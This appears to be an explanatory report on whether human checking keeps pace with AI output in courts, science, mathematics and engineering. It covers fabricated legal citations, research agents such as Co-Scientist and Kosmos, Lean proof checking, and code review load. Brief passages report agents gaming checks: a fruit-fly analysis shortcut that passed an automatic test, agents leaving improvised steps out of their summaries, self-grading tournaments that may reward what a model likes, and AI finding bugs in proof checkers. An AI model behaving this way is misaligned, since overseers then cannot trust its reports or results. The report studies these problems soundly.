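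AI can also do much of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real appeal briefs written before 2022 and asked an agent based on GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, to find them. It caught:

- 100% of citations to nonexistent cases
- 97.1% of citations that gave one case's name and another's reference
- 84.0% of real cases cited for something they don't support
- 82.6% of inaccurate quotations
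- 18.2% of wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often lack the official page numbering.

These figures measure how many planted errors the agent found, not how often it raised a false alarm, so a lawyer would still have to check whatever it flagged. It would probably have caught the six invented cases in the Mississippi dispute. It sometimes misses errors like the false descriptions in *Leiske*, which are also the type that a careful human reader is most useful for catching.

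### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges are responsible for their rulings, but no opponent reviews a ruling before it takes effect. In June and July 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings with errors that came from AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations in it, and later said that an intern had used ChatGPT. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued the other ruling, which temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges.

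Judge Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted phrases that don't appear in the law, and cited statements from four people who appear nowhere in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The state's lawyers reported errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist.

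Wingate (2025) later explained in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with an early draft, which went onto the public docket by mistake. His office normally put drafts through several levels of review, including citation checks, but this one had skipped them. He said that a second clerk would now review every draft, and that his staff would print each cited case and attach it to the final draft.

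Attaching the cases is a sensible change because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It makes the check a physical step in the workflow, so it doesn't depend on each person's memory. It also gives the judge the text to compare with the draft, although someone still has to read it.

On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction Wingate had later issued in the case and reassigned the case to a different judge. The majority described his errors as "extraordinarily grave" but imposed no penalty. In November, a New York state senator introduced a bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated legal authority. According to Brinsa, the bill also covers materially false descriptions of real cases.

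### Rules that require verification

In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all filings but decided against it. In *Lnu v. Blanche* in June, the Ninth Circuit required only one firm to certify its filings, for two years, and suspended two of its lawyers for six months.

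It's unclear how much a general rule adds for lawyers. Rule 11 already required the Mississippi lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, and a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it could do the same with a certificate. The rule may do more for people who represent themselves, since they might not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Liu and colleagues note that courts' guides for these people, such as New Jersey's, don't mention this risk.

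People without lawyers also need a way to check citations. Many US opinions are available only in paid databases, though the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools that compare citations with court records. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen filings automatically on arrival. A court could then return a brief with an unrecognised citation and ask for a copy of the case. This would catch many fakes even if the people filing them had not checked, but a gap in the database could delay a genuine filing.

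### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that handles private disputes, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025) describes how a case proceeds:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises their submissions, and each party confirms or corrects the summary.
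3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator with special training reviews the draft and revises it if necessary.
5. The human arbitrator finalises and issues the award, which is binding.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system at launch handled only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents. The association planned to extend it to other industries and larger claims. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) adds that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

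The second step makes good use of the parties' knowledge and self-interest. A builder will notice if the summary says the roof was finished in June instead of April, and has a strong reason to object. But the parties don't see the AI's draft award, so they can't challenge its reasoning before the arbitrator decides. They see the reasoning only in the final award, which US courts can overturn only on very narrow grounds. The human arbitrator is therefore the only check on how the AI applied the law.

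The association estimates from its own early testing that the system resolves these disputes 20% to 25% faster and at least 35% more cheaply. Those figures don't measure whether the awards are as good. The association's launch materials don't give the number of drafts that arbitrators have changed. That number, like the agreement rates in Utah's pilots, couldn't be used to tell good drafts from careless review.

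### Do AI recommendations sway judges?

More than 60% of US federal judges have used AI at least once, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026). The best experiment on how a recommendation affects a real judge is older and used a simpler tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) covered about 1,900 cases at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly selected half of them, the judge received a recommendation and scores that estimated how likely the person was to miss a court date or commit a new crime. In the other half, the judge decided without them.

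The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. Tentative evidence suggested that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom the scores rated as risky.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same trial, found that the recommendations did not clearly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions to require cash bail. An accurate decision means requiring cash only from people who would otherwise have missed court or reoffended. Replacing the judge with the scoring system, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions worse. In the medical trials, by contrast, AI alone often did at least as well as the professional.

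The bail study's result comes from one judge in one county, who may have been unusually good or unusually stubborn. A score is also easier to ignore than a finished draft, because a judge who rejects a draft has to write a new opinion. Drafts could therefore influence judges more than the study suggests, but far fewer experiments have tested this directly.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people in courts check documents. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that in preliminary evaluations at the Los Angeles Superior Court, reviewers of debt claims made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time with AI support. In that project the AI helps with checking, which is a different task from writing a decision for a judge to approve.

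### Experiments that courts could run

A court could find out how often lawyers fail to check by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings. Comparing the results with filings from before 2022 would show how many errors AI has added. Courts could also randomly assign filers to sign as they do now, to certify that they have personally opened each case, or to receive an automatic citation report before they file. If 1% of filings contain a fake citation and one of the two new measures halves that rate, courts would need about 4,700 filings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking that many by hand would be laborious, but it would be manageable with a citation checker.

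An experiment on drafts could be much smaller. Researchers could give arbitrators or retired judges the same closely balanced file. Half would also get a draft favouring the builder, and the other half a draft favouring the owner. If 60% found for the builder with the first draft and 40% with the second, at least one in five would have decided differently with the other draft. About 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap that large. A third group could record a tentative decision before seeing any draft, to test whether forming a view first keeps their judgment independent of it.

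## In science, can results be checked as fast as agents produce them?

Whether checking can keep up with agents in science depends mostly on what the agents claim. A computer can check a proof in seconds if it is written in the right format, but people may need years to find out whether a drug helps patients.

### How Co-Scientist picks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents, all running on the language model Gemini, that propose research hypotheses and criticise each other's proposals. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe how it works. A scientist types in a goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a particular cancer, along with any limits on the methods. Then:

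1. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
2. A reflection agent plays the part of a peer reviewer and assesses whether each hypothesis is plausible and new.
3. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
4. An evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses, for example by combining two of them, and the new versions enter the tournament too.
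5. A final agent summarises the best hypotheses for the scientist, who decides which to test.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In the standard version, if two hypotheses have ratings *A* and *B*, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above its rival should therefore win about 76% of the time. Its rating rises a little if it wins and falls by more if it loses. Updating ratings this way produces a ranking without comparing every possible pair.

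But a win means only that the model rated one hypothesis above another. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that such tournaments and debates usually "reduce to one model grading another". Co-Scientist's ratings kept rising the longer it ran, which could mean that its hypotheses improved or only that it got better at writing ones that Gemini rates highly.

Human experts gave weaker support. They ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on 11 biomedical research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals, a difference that small could easily be chance.

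### Eight drugs in the laboratory

Laboratory tests are better evidence. Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist consider 78,200 pairings of 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists read its 30 top-ranked suggestions and chose five drugs to test on cancer cells. Three of the five slowed the cells' growth. One of the three, binimetinib, wasn't a complete surprise, since it had already been through a trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, where it did little on its own.

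The team then gave Co-Scientist the harder task of finding drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. This time it received no expert feedback while it worked. Experts picked three drugs from its list, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

KIRA6 halved growth in one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, and in three other lines at 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. In the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison, it did so at 180 nanomolar. A useful drug should harm the cancer at doses that spare other cells, so the 18-fold difference for the first line is promising, but the drug was less effective against two of the four leukaemia lines than against the comparison cells. Gottweis and colleagues describe these experiments as an early check and not a substitute for the animal and patient studies that a treatment needs.

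For this result, people chose the disease, supplied the list of drugs, helped choose the cells, narrowed 30 suggestions to five and ran the experiments. The study didn't test the 25 suggestions that the oncologists passed over, or drugs that oncologists had picked without Co-Scientist, so it can't show how much of the success came from Co-Scientist's ranking and how much from the oncologists' selection.

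The tests also show how far checking lags behind proposing. The team tested eight single drugs and seven combinations, a tiny fraction of what the system could propose. In another of the project's experiments, checking was quick only because a research group had already done the lab work, which it had not yet published. Co-Scientist took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched what the group had found.

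### Kosmos and its reports

Co-Scientist leaves the experiments to people. Kosmos, an agent system from the company Edison Scientific, also analyses data. A scientist gives it a dataset and an open-ended objective, and it works for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle it runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches, adds the results to a shared record, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers, and produces three or four final reports. Every statement in these reports cites the code or paper it is based on.

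To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but accuracy varied by type of statement. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
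|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The interpretation figure comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Kosmos's developers also ran the evaluation and chose the reports. Still, the gap is large, and compounding errors would help explain it. If an interpretation depends on one data claim and one literature claim, and errors are independent, both claims will be right only about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821), before counting any mistakes the agent makes in combining them.

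One of Kosmos's successes shows how an interpretation can go beyond good data. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and closely reproduced an unpublished finding that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out that the brains were also making these building blocks from scratch. But the dataset recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it, so Mitchener and colleagues say this conclusion can't be definitive. A scientist who reran the code would get the same numbers and might not notice the problem.

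Checking one 12-hour run properly would take roughly three working weeks. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At those rates, rechecking the 55 data claims and 28 literature claims would take 117 hours, before anyone considered the interpretations. The run may still be worthwhile, since scientists who collaborated on the project estimated that the findings of a full run would have taken them about six months. But a laboratory that started a new run every night would soon have far more reports than it could check.

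The links to code and papers should make checking faster than this estimate suggests. They may also make checking less independent, because a scientist who starts from the agent's code can easily accept its assumptions.

Researchers who use other agents report similar trouble. *Atlas* (2026) describes interviews with 12 researchers and engineers whose coding agents ran from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. The participants found it hard to tell how an agent's outputs advanced the research goal. Writing a plan in advance helped only partly, because the agent still had to choose which hypotheses to pursue and how to resolve ambiguities. One participant built a system that linked each task to the instruction it came from.

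### The right number from the wrong method

An agent can also reach a correct result in a way that scientists shouldn't trust. Passi and Singh distinguish a *method* from an agent's *working*. A method is an agreed, often validated way of doing a task, which lets others trust, reproduce or challenge the result. An agent's working is whatever it did to finish the task, including steps it improvised when it met an error. The working may follow a sound method, but a correct output doesn't show that it did.

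Passi and Singh saw the difference in the computational biology laboratory they studied. In one task, an agent received data from videos of fruit flies and had to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates averages for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent's figures fell within the margin the researchers had set, so they would have passed an automatic test.

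The team reviewed the agent's method and found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another set of flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer. It also discards the variation between flies, which a scientist needs to judge whether the light had any effect.

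Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk as "stance" (the leg is on the ground) or "swing" (the leg is in the air). The agent had to calculate each leg's speed from its position in successive video frames, smooth the noise and apply a cutoff. It also had to match the result with a second file showing when the fly was walking, because the labels mean nothing while the fly is grooming.

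Ryo described an error that can occur here. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label can shift by one frame and describe the wrong moment. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

Ryo had a check for some problems in this task. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so on a graph, one leg's line should rise as the other's falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong. The check takes seconds, but it wouldn't catch the one-frame shift, because the legs would still alternate. A test recording in which the researchers know exactly when each leg lifts would be better for that.

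Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, write that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion set in advance. The criterion needs care, because in the fruit-fly tasks the shortcut met the one the researchers had set. Running the agent on several datasets, including one with a very unusual fly, would probably have exposed the shortcut without anyone reading the log.

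### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics is the best case for fast checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An expert who needed a week to check each manuscript would take almost 14 years to check all 722.

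OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) regard this as normal for research mathematics.

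About 45% of the manuscripts, but none of the three withdrawn ones, came with code for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. To use Lean, an author writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Checking proofs this way addresses the problem that no mathematician can personally verify every result they use, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

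The kernel checks every step, however long the proof is or obvious the step looks, and it can be very fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one checker can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Very large proofs need more computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the mathematician the company asked to look at it had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to compile it.

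The checker is software and can have bugs. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and Lean's developers responded by adding several independent checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own soundness. A false proof would have to get past all of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to confirm an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner, who created con-leche, hasn't yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

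### What the proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people must still decide whether that is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. If someone wrote this in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement would be false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

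That mistake would be harmless, because nobody could prove the false statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If an author accidentally writes a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd, the checker will accept a proof of almost anything about them, because no such numbers exist.

The time it takes to check the statement varies greatly. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines and uses a definition already in Mathlib. An expert can read them in minutes and use a computer to check the proof.

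By contrast, the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system has proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. According to a November post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, nobody was known to have carefully checked all of the definitions of one important family of groups. The completed proof is itself good evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail.

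People also have to check that the code and the paper are about the same theorem. Of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that dates from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could still have been misled.

A proof checker also cannot tell whether a result matters. It treats a famous conjecture and a pointless calculation the same way. Mathematicians have to decide which results open up new questions and which deserve a place in the shared library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that rushing to translate all of mathematics into code could do "lasting damage". Proof checkers cannot assess academic conduct either.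 Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports complaints by mathematicians about an earlier set of OpenAI results, although OpenAI said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

### Using AI to check papers

Most sciences have nothing like Lean, but AI can still reduce the work of human checking. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures, in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

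If each flag takes ten minutes to examine, an hour's work would turn up about five real mistakes and one false alarm. That seems a good use of a reviewer's time, although most of the mistakes were minor. The precision figure doesn't measure how many mistakes GPT-5 missed, so a paper with no flags isn't necessarily sound. The tool was also designed not to assess whether a paper was new or important.

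AI can also advise reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised study at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. An AI system read reviews and privately pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks to the reviewers, who could ignore the feedback. More than 20,000 reviews were eligible for this feedback.

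Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adding an average of 80 words. Researchers who compared the versions without knowing which was which found the revised reviews more informative. This is good evidence that AI can get some reviewers to write more useful reviews. It doesn't show that they caught more errors, and longer reviews take authors longer to answer.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

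*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a clear way to tell whether the answer is right, as with a Lean proof. Designing a good research programme is open-ended because experts may disagree about what counts as success even after seeing the result.

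Recent tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, fit this view. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and success is much easier to reward when a computer can check the answer.

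If the gap persists, agents will improve fastest on work that is easy to check, and scientists will spend more of their time on claims that are hard to check. Bainbridge described a similar pattern in industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the hardest tasks to the operators. The lower accuracy of Kosmos's interpretations fits this pattern, though Kosmos is a year old and newer models may interpret data better.

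However, most projects include both verifiable and open-ended work. Any suitable laboratory can verify whether KIRA6 slows a certain line of leukaemia cells, but not whether it is worth the next two years of a team's time. Scientists can also make more work verifiable by inventing better tests, as the developers of Lean did for proofs.

### Measuring the cost of a check

To measure how well checking keeps up, researchers could plant known errors in agents' reports, including shortcuts like the single fly. They could then randomly give scientists the report alone, the report with its code, or the report with an AI checker's flags, and count the serious errors found per hour and the correct claims wrongly rejected. If scientists with an AI checker found twice as many errors per hour, a laboratory could check twice as much of what its agents produced, or check it more thoroughly.

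For hypotheses, a laboratory could test three groups of drugs without telling the staff which was which: the AI's top-ranked candidates, those experts picked from the AI's list, and those experts picked without AI. It would need about 42 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 30% one. Many laboratories could run cell tests on that scale, which would separate the value of the AI's ranking from that of expert judgment much better than testing eight drugs can.

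An easier experiment would use OpenAI's manuscripts. Mathematicians could randomly choose 100 that have no Lean code, check them in full and record the hours spent. If five had fatal errors, the true rate among manuscripts without Lean code would probably be between about 2% and 11%. Comparing the hours spent with the hours needed to check formal statements would show how much human time Lean saves.

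## In engineering, what does approval of AI work rest on?

An engineer usually has to approve a design before anyone can see how it performs. The approval may rest on a close reading of the drawings, a repeated calculation, a simulation, a prototype test, or trust in whoever did the work. Agents make relying on trust more tempting because they produce designs and code much faster than engineers can read them.

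### Responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer signs and seals the drawings for a bridge or a public building. The seal certifies that the engineer did or directed the work and makes the engineer answerable for the result, but it doesn't guarantee that the structure will never fail.

Engineers call the duty behind the seal "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) cites a model law that defines it as "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". The engineer must be actively involved from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing drawings that someone else has finished isn't enough. This standard is stricter than the rule for lawyers in US federal courts, who can comply by thoroughly checking a draft they had no part in writing.

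Suppose an agent designs a footbridge and an engineer then reads the finished drawings. Even if every dimension is right, the engineer has only reviewed the work after the fact. To be in responsible charge, the engineer might set the loads the bridge must carry, choose steel or timber, and decide the type of foundation before the agent works out the details. The agent could still do nearly all the calculation and drafting.

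Engineering bodies agree that a person remains responsible. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, holds the licensed engineer responsible for engineering decisions "regardless of how AI is used during project delivery". It also calls for rigorous verification and professional review of AI outputs. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted a policy in 2024 that rules out AI as a replacement for a licensed engineer's judgment.

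How closely the engineer must supervise an agent is less clear. Engineers have always delegated calculations to junior colleagues, but they can expect those colleagues to answer truthfully when asked what they did. An agent may improvise a step and leave it out of its summary. According to NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), a working group is still examining how agents and other AI affect engineers' obligations.

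### How an agent simulates consequences

Engineers often approve a design because a simulation predicts that it will work. To run a simulation, an agent needs a model of the system, a set of scenarios, and a measure of success. The model may consist of physical equations, or it may be a faster program trained on earlier simulations or measurements to predict the result without solving the equations.

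The grid operator from the start of this reference wants to open a switch so that a crew can repair a power line. The agent might combine five levels of demand, four kinds of weather and the failure of any one of 30 other lines into 600 scenarios. If a detailed simulation takes a minute, running all 600 takes ten hours, while a learned substitute might finish in a few seconds. The agent could then report the highest temperature that any line reaches.

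Current heats a power line. In a simplified physical model, a certain line carrying *I* amps is 10 × (*I*/500)² degrees Celsius hotter than the surrounding air. Suppose the learned substitute was trained only on currents between 400 and 600 amps. The curve is nearly straight over that range, so the substitute has learned the straight line 0.04 × *I* − 9.6.

| Current (amps) | Temperature rise, physical model | Temperature rise, learned substitute |
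|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.4°C | 6.4°C |
| 500 | 10.0°C | 10.4°C |
| 600 | 14.4°C | 14.4°C |
| 1,000 | 40.0°C | 30.4°C |

Within the tested range, the substitute is accurate to within 0.4°C. But opening the switch would push 1,000 amps through this line in 40°C air, which is outside that range. The substitute predicts a line temperature of 70.4°C, below the limit of 75°C. The real temperature would be 80°C, and the line could sag into a tree.

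An operator who saw "70°C, limit 75°C, average test error 0.3°C" would have good reason to approve, and more tests between 400 and 600 amps wouldn't reveal the problem. The operator needs to see the range of currents used to train the substitute and a warning that this scenario lies outside it. The agent should also rerun such scenarios with the physical model.

The physical model has limits too. Its figure of a 10°C rise at 500 amps assumes a light breeze. If the wind drops and the line sheds heat only three-quarters as well, the rise at 1,000 amps is about 53°C. The operator therefore also needs the list of scenarios, because even a perfect model can't reveal a danger in weather that nobody simulated.

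In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that regulators ask similar questions about AI in aviation, including where a system's intended range of use ends and whether its tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions. EASA adds that a tool may not need formal approval, which aviation engineers call qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on those outputs in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

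An engineer can justify approving AI work by checking the result, or by relying on a tool that has passed suitable tests and using it only within the range those tests covered. Glancing at the output of an untested tool is not enough to justify approval.

### Advice for air traffic managers

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is an AI-supported advisory system for US air traffic managers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced it around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. FAA specialists analyse its output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether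 to adopt the recommendations, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

By 10 November, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help. The FAA says they saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The time saved adds up to 30 hours in seven weeks. These savings depend on an estimate of how long each flight would otherwise have taken, and they measure efficiency rather than safety.

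The FAA then extended SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres, 50 days after the launch, although it had planned a 90-day evaluation. More than two dozen lawmakers had asked it in October to suspend the system until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. House Democrats were still asking for details two weeks after the expansion, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. (The FAA halted all US departures for over four hours on 13 November, but officials didn't link this to SMART, as Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, reports.)

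The expansion raises the same problem as the power line. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that sceptics doubt whether technology that helps airline dispatchers can scale up to the entire US airspace. A less crowded route can save one flight ten minutes, but it becomes crowded if a hundred flights receive the same advice. Results from the Washington area are therefore limited evidence of what will happen when the whole country uses the system.

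NASA, the FAA and three airlines ran a rerouting tool for four years around Dallas and Houston. It finds departing flights that could benefit from a different route and handles the messages between dispatchers and controllers. At Houston in the 2025 financial year, it identified 3,870 candidates, and airlines approved 62% of them, or about 2,400. It predicted the departure runway with over 90% accuracy, and it predicted departure times better than the FAA's existing system at every airport.

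This is a better evaluation than SMART's early results because it compares forecasts with what happened. The 62% approval rate suggests that airlines weren't accepting every reroute by default, but the rate can't show whether they refused the right ones. NASA could study that by comparing delays on flights whose airlines refused a reroute with delays on similar flights whose airlines accepted one.

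### Europe's levels of aviation AI

EASA sorts aviation AI by how much the system does and how much is left to people. The examples here are illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting old maintenance reports |
| 1 | Assists a person's analysis or decision | Recommending a new route |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Changing the route while a controller watches and can reverse it |
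| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Routing drones with nobody watching |

SMART fits Level 1 because FAA staff decide what to do with its recommendations. A coding agent that edits files while a developer watches would be at Level 2 if EASA's scheme covered office software. The levels help describe who acts, but a Level 1 system can still be dangerous if people approve advice they cannot check. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

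### More code and less reading

Software is a good place to study how people review large volumes of AI work, because companies record every change. A developer submits a change as a pull request, a colleague may read it and comment, and someone then merges it into the product. If the change causes problems, a developer can revert it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Submissions per developer roughly doubled, and AI came to write about 90% of them. The company's total submissions reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Automated review also replaced some of the human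 review.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while all changes grew by a factor of 1.8. If developers had reverted 5 of every 100 changes before, the same developers would now revert 7 of every 180. Users would therefore meet somewhat more faulty changes in total, even though each change was less likely to be faulty.

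This is decent evidence that a company can read less of its code without an obvious collapse in quality. But developers revert a change only when they notice a fault in it, and they may fix some faults with a new change instead. He and colleagues also warn that the steady share of changes merged is weak evidence of quality, because the review that decides what gets merged had become more lenient or automated.

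Some faults also take a long time to appear. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, recounts Microsoft's explanation of an outage in November 2026. A July update contained a bug that did no harm for over three months, until an unusual load made the servers lock up. The outage lasted almost 24 hours. That update would have looked like a success in a count of reverts made in August. But Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff believes people had written and reviewed the code in the usual way. If so, reading the code hadn't caught the bug either.

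Reviewers elsewhere seem to be writing fewer comments too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no sign of AI, the figure was 46%. The fall in both groups suggests that the extra code produced with AI may leave reviewers less time for every change. Or AI may now find problems before a colleague has to comment on them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their reviews.

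Other data are more worrying. Woodruff cites an analysis by Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, in which production incidents per change more than tripled on teams that used AI heavily. That is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' result, although the companies differ and an incident isn't the same as a revert. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, paddo (2026) reports that Faros also found a 31.3% rise in changes merged without review. As paddo notes, the data don't link each reviewed change to its later failure, so they can't show that less review caused the incidents.

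AI also increases coding more than it increases finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, coding activity per release more than doubled. Review may be slowing releases, but so may testing or deciding what customers want.

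### Plans and tests as substitutes for reading

Developers who can't read everything look for shortcuts. In the study of experienced developers mentioned earlier, by Dhanorkar and colleagues, they trusted the agent's plan and code that passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts of a program). Mitchell and colleagues report that these developers became "cognitively distant" from the code, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. They could also rely too heavily on an agent when using a programming language that was new to them.

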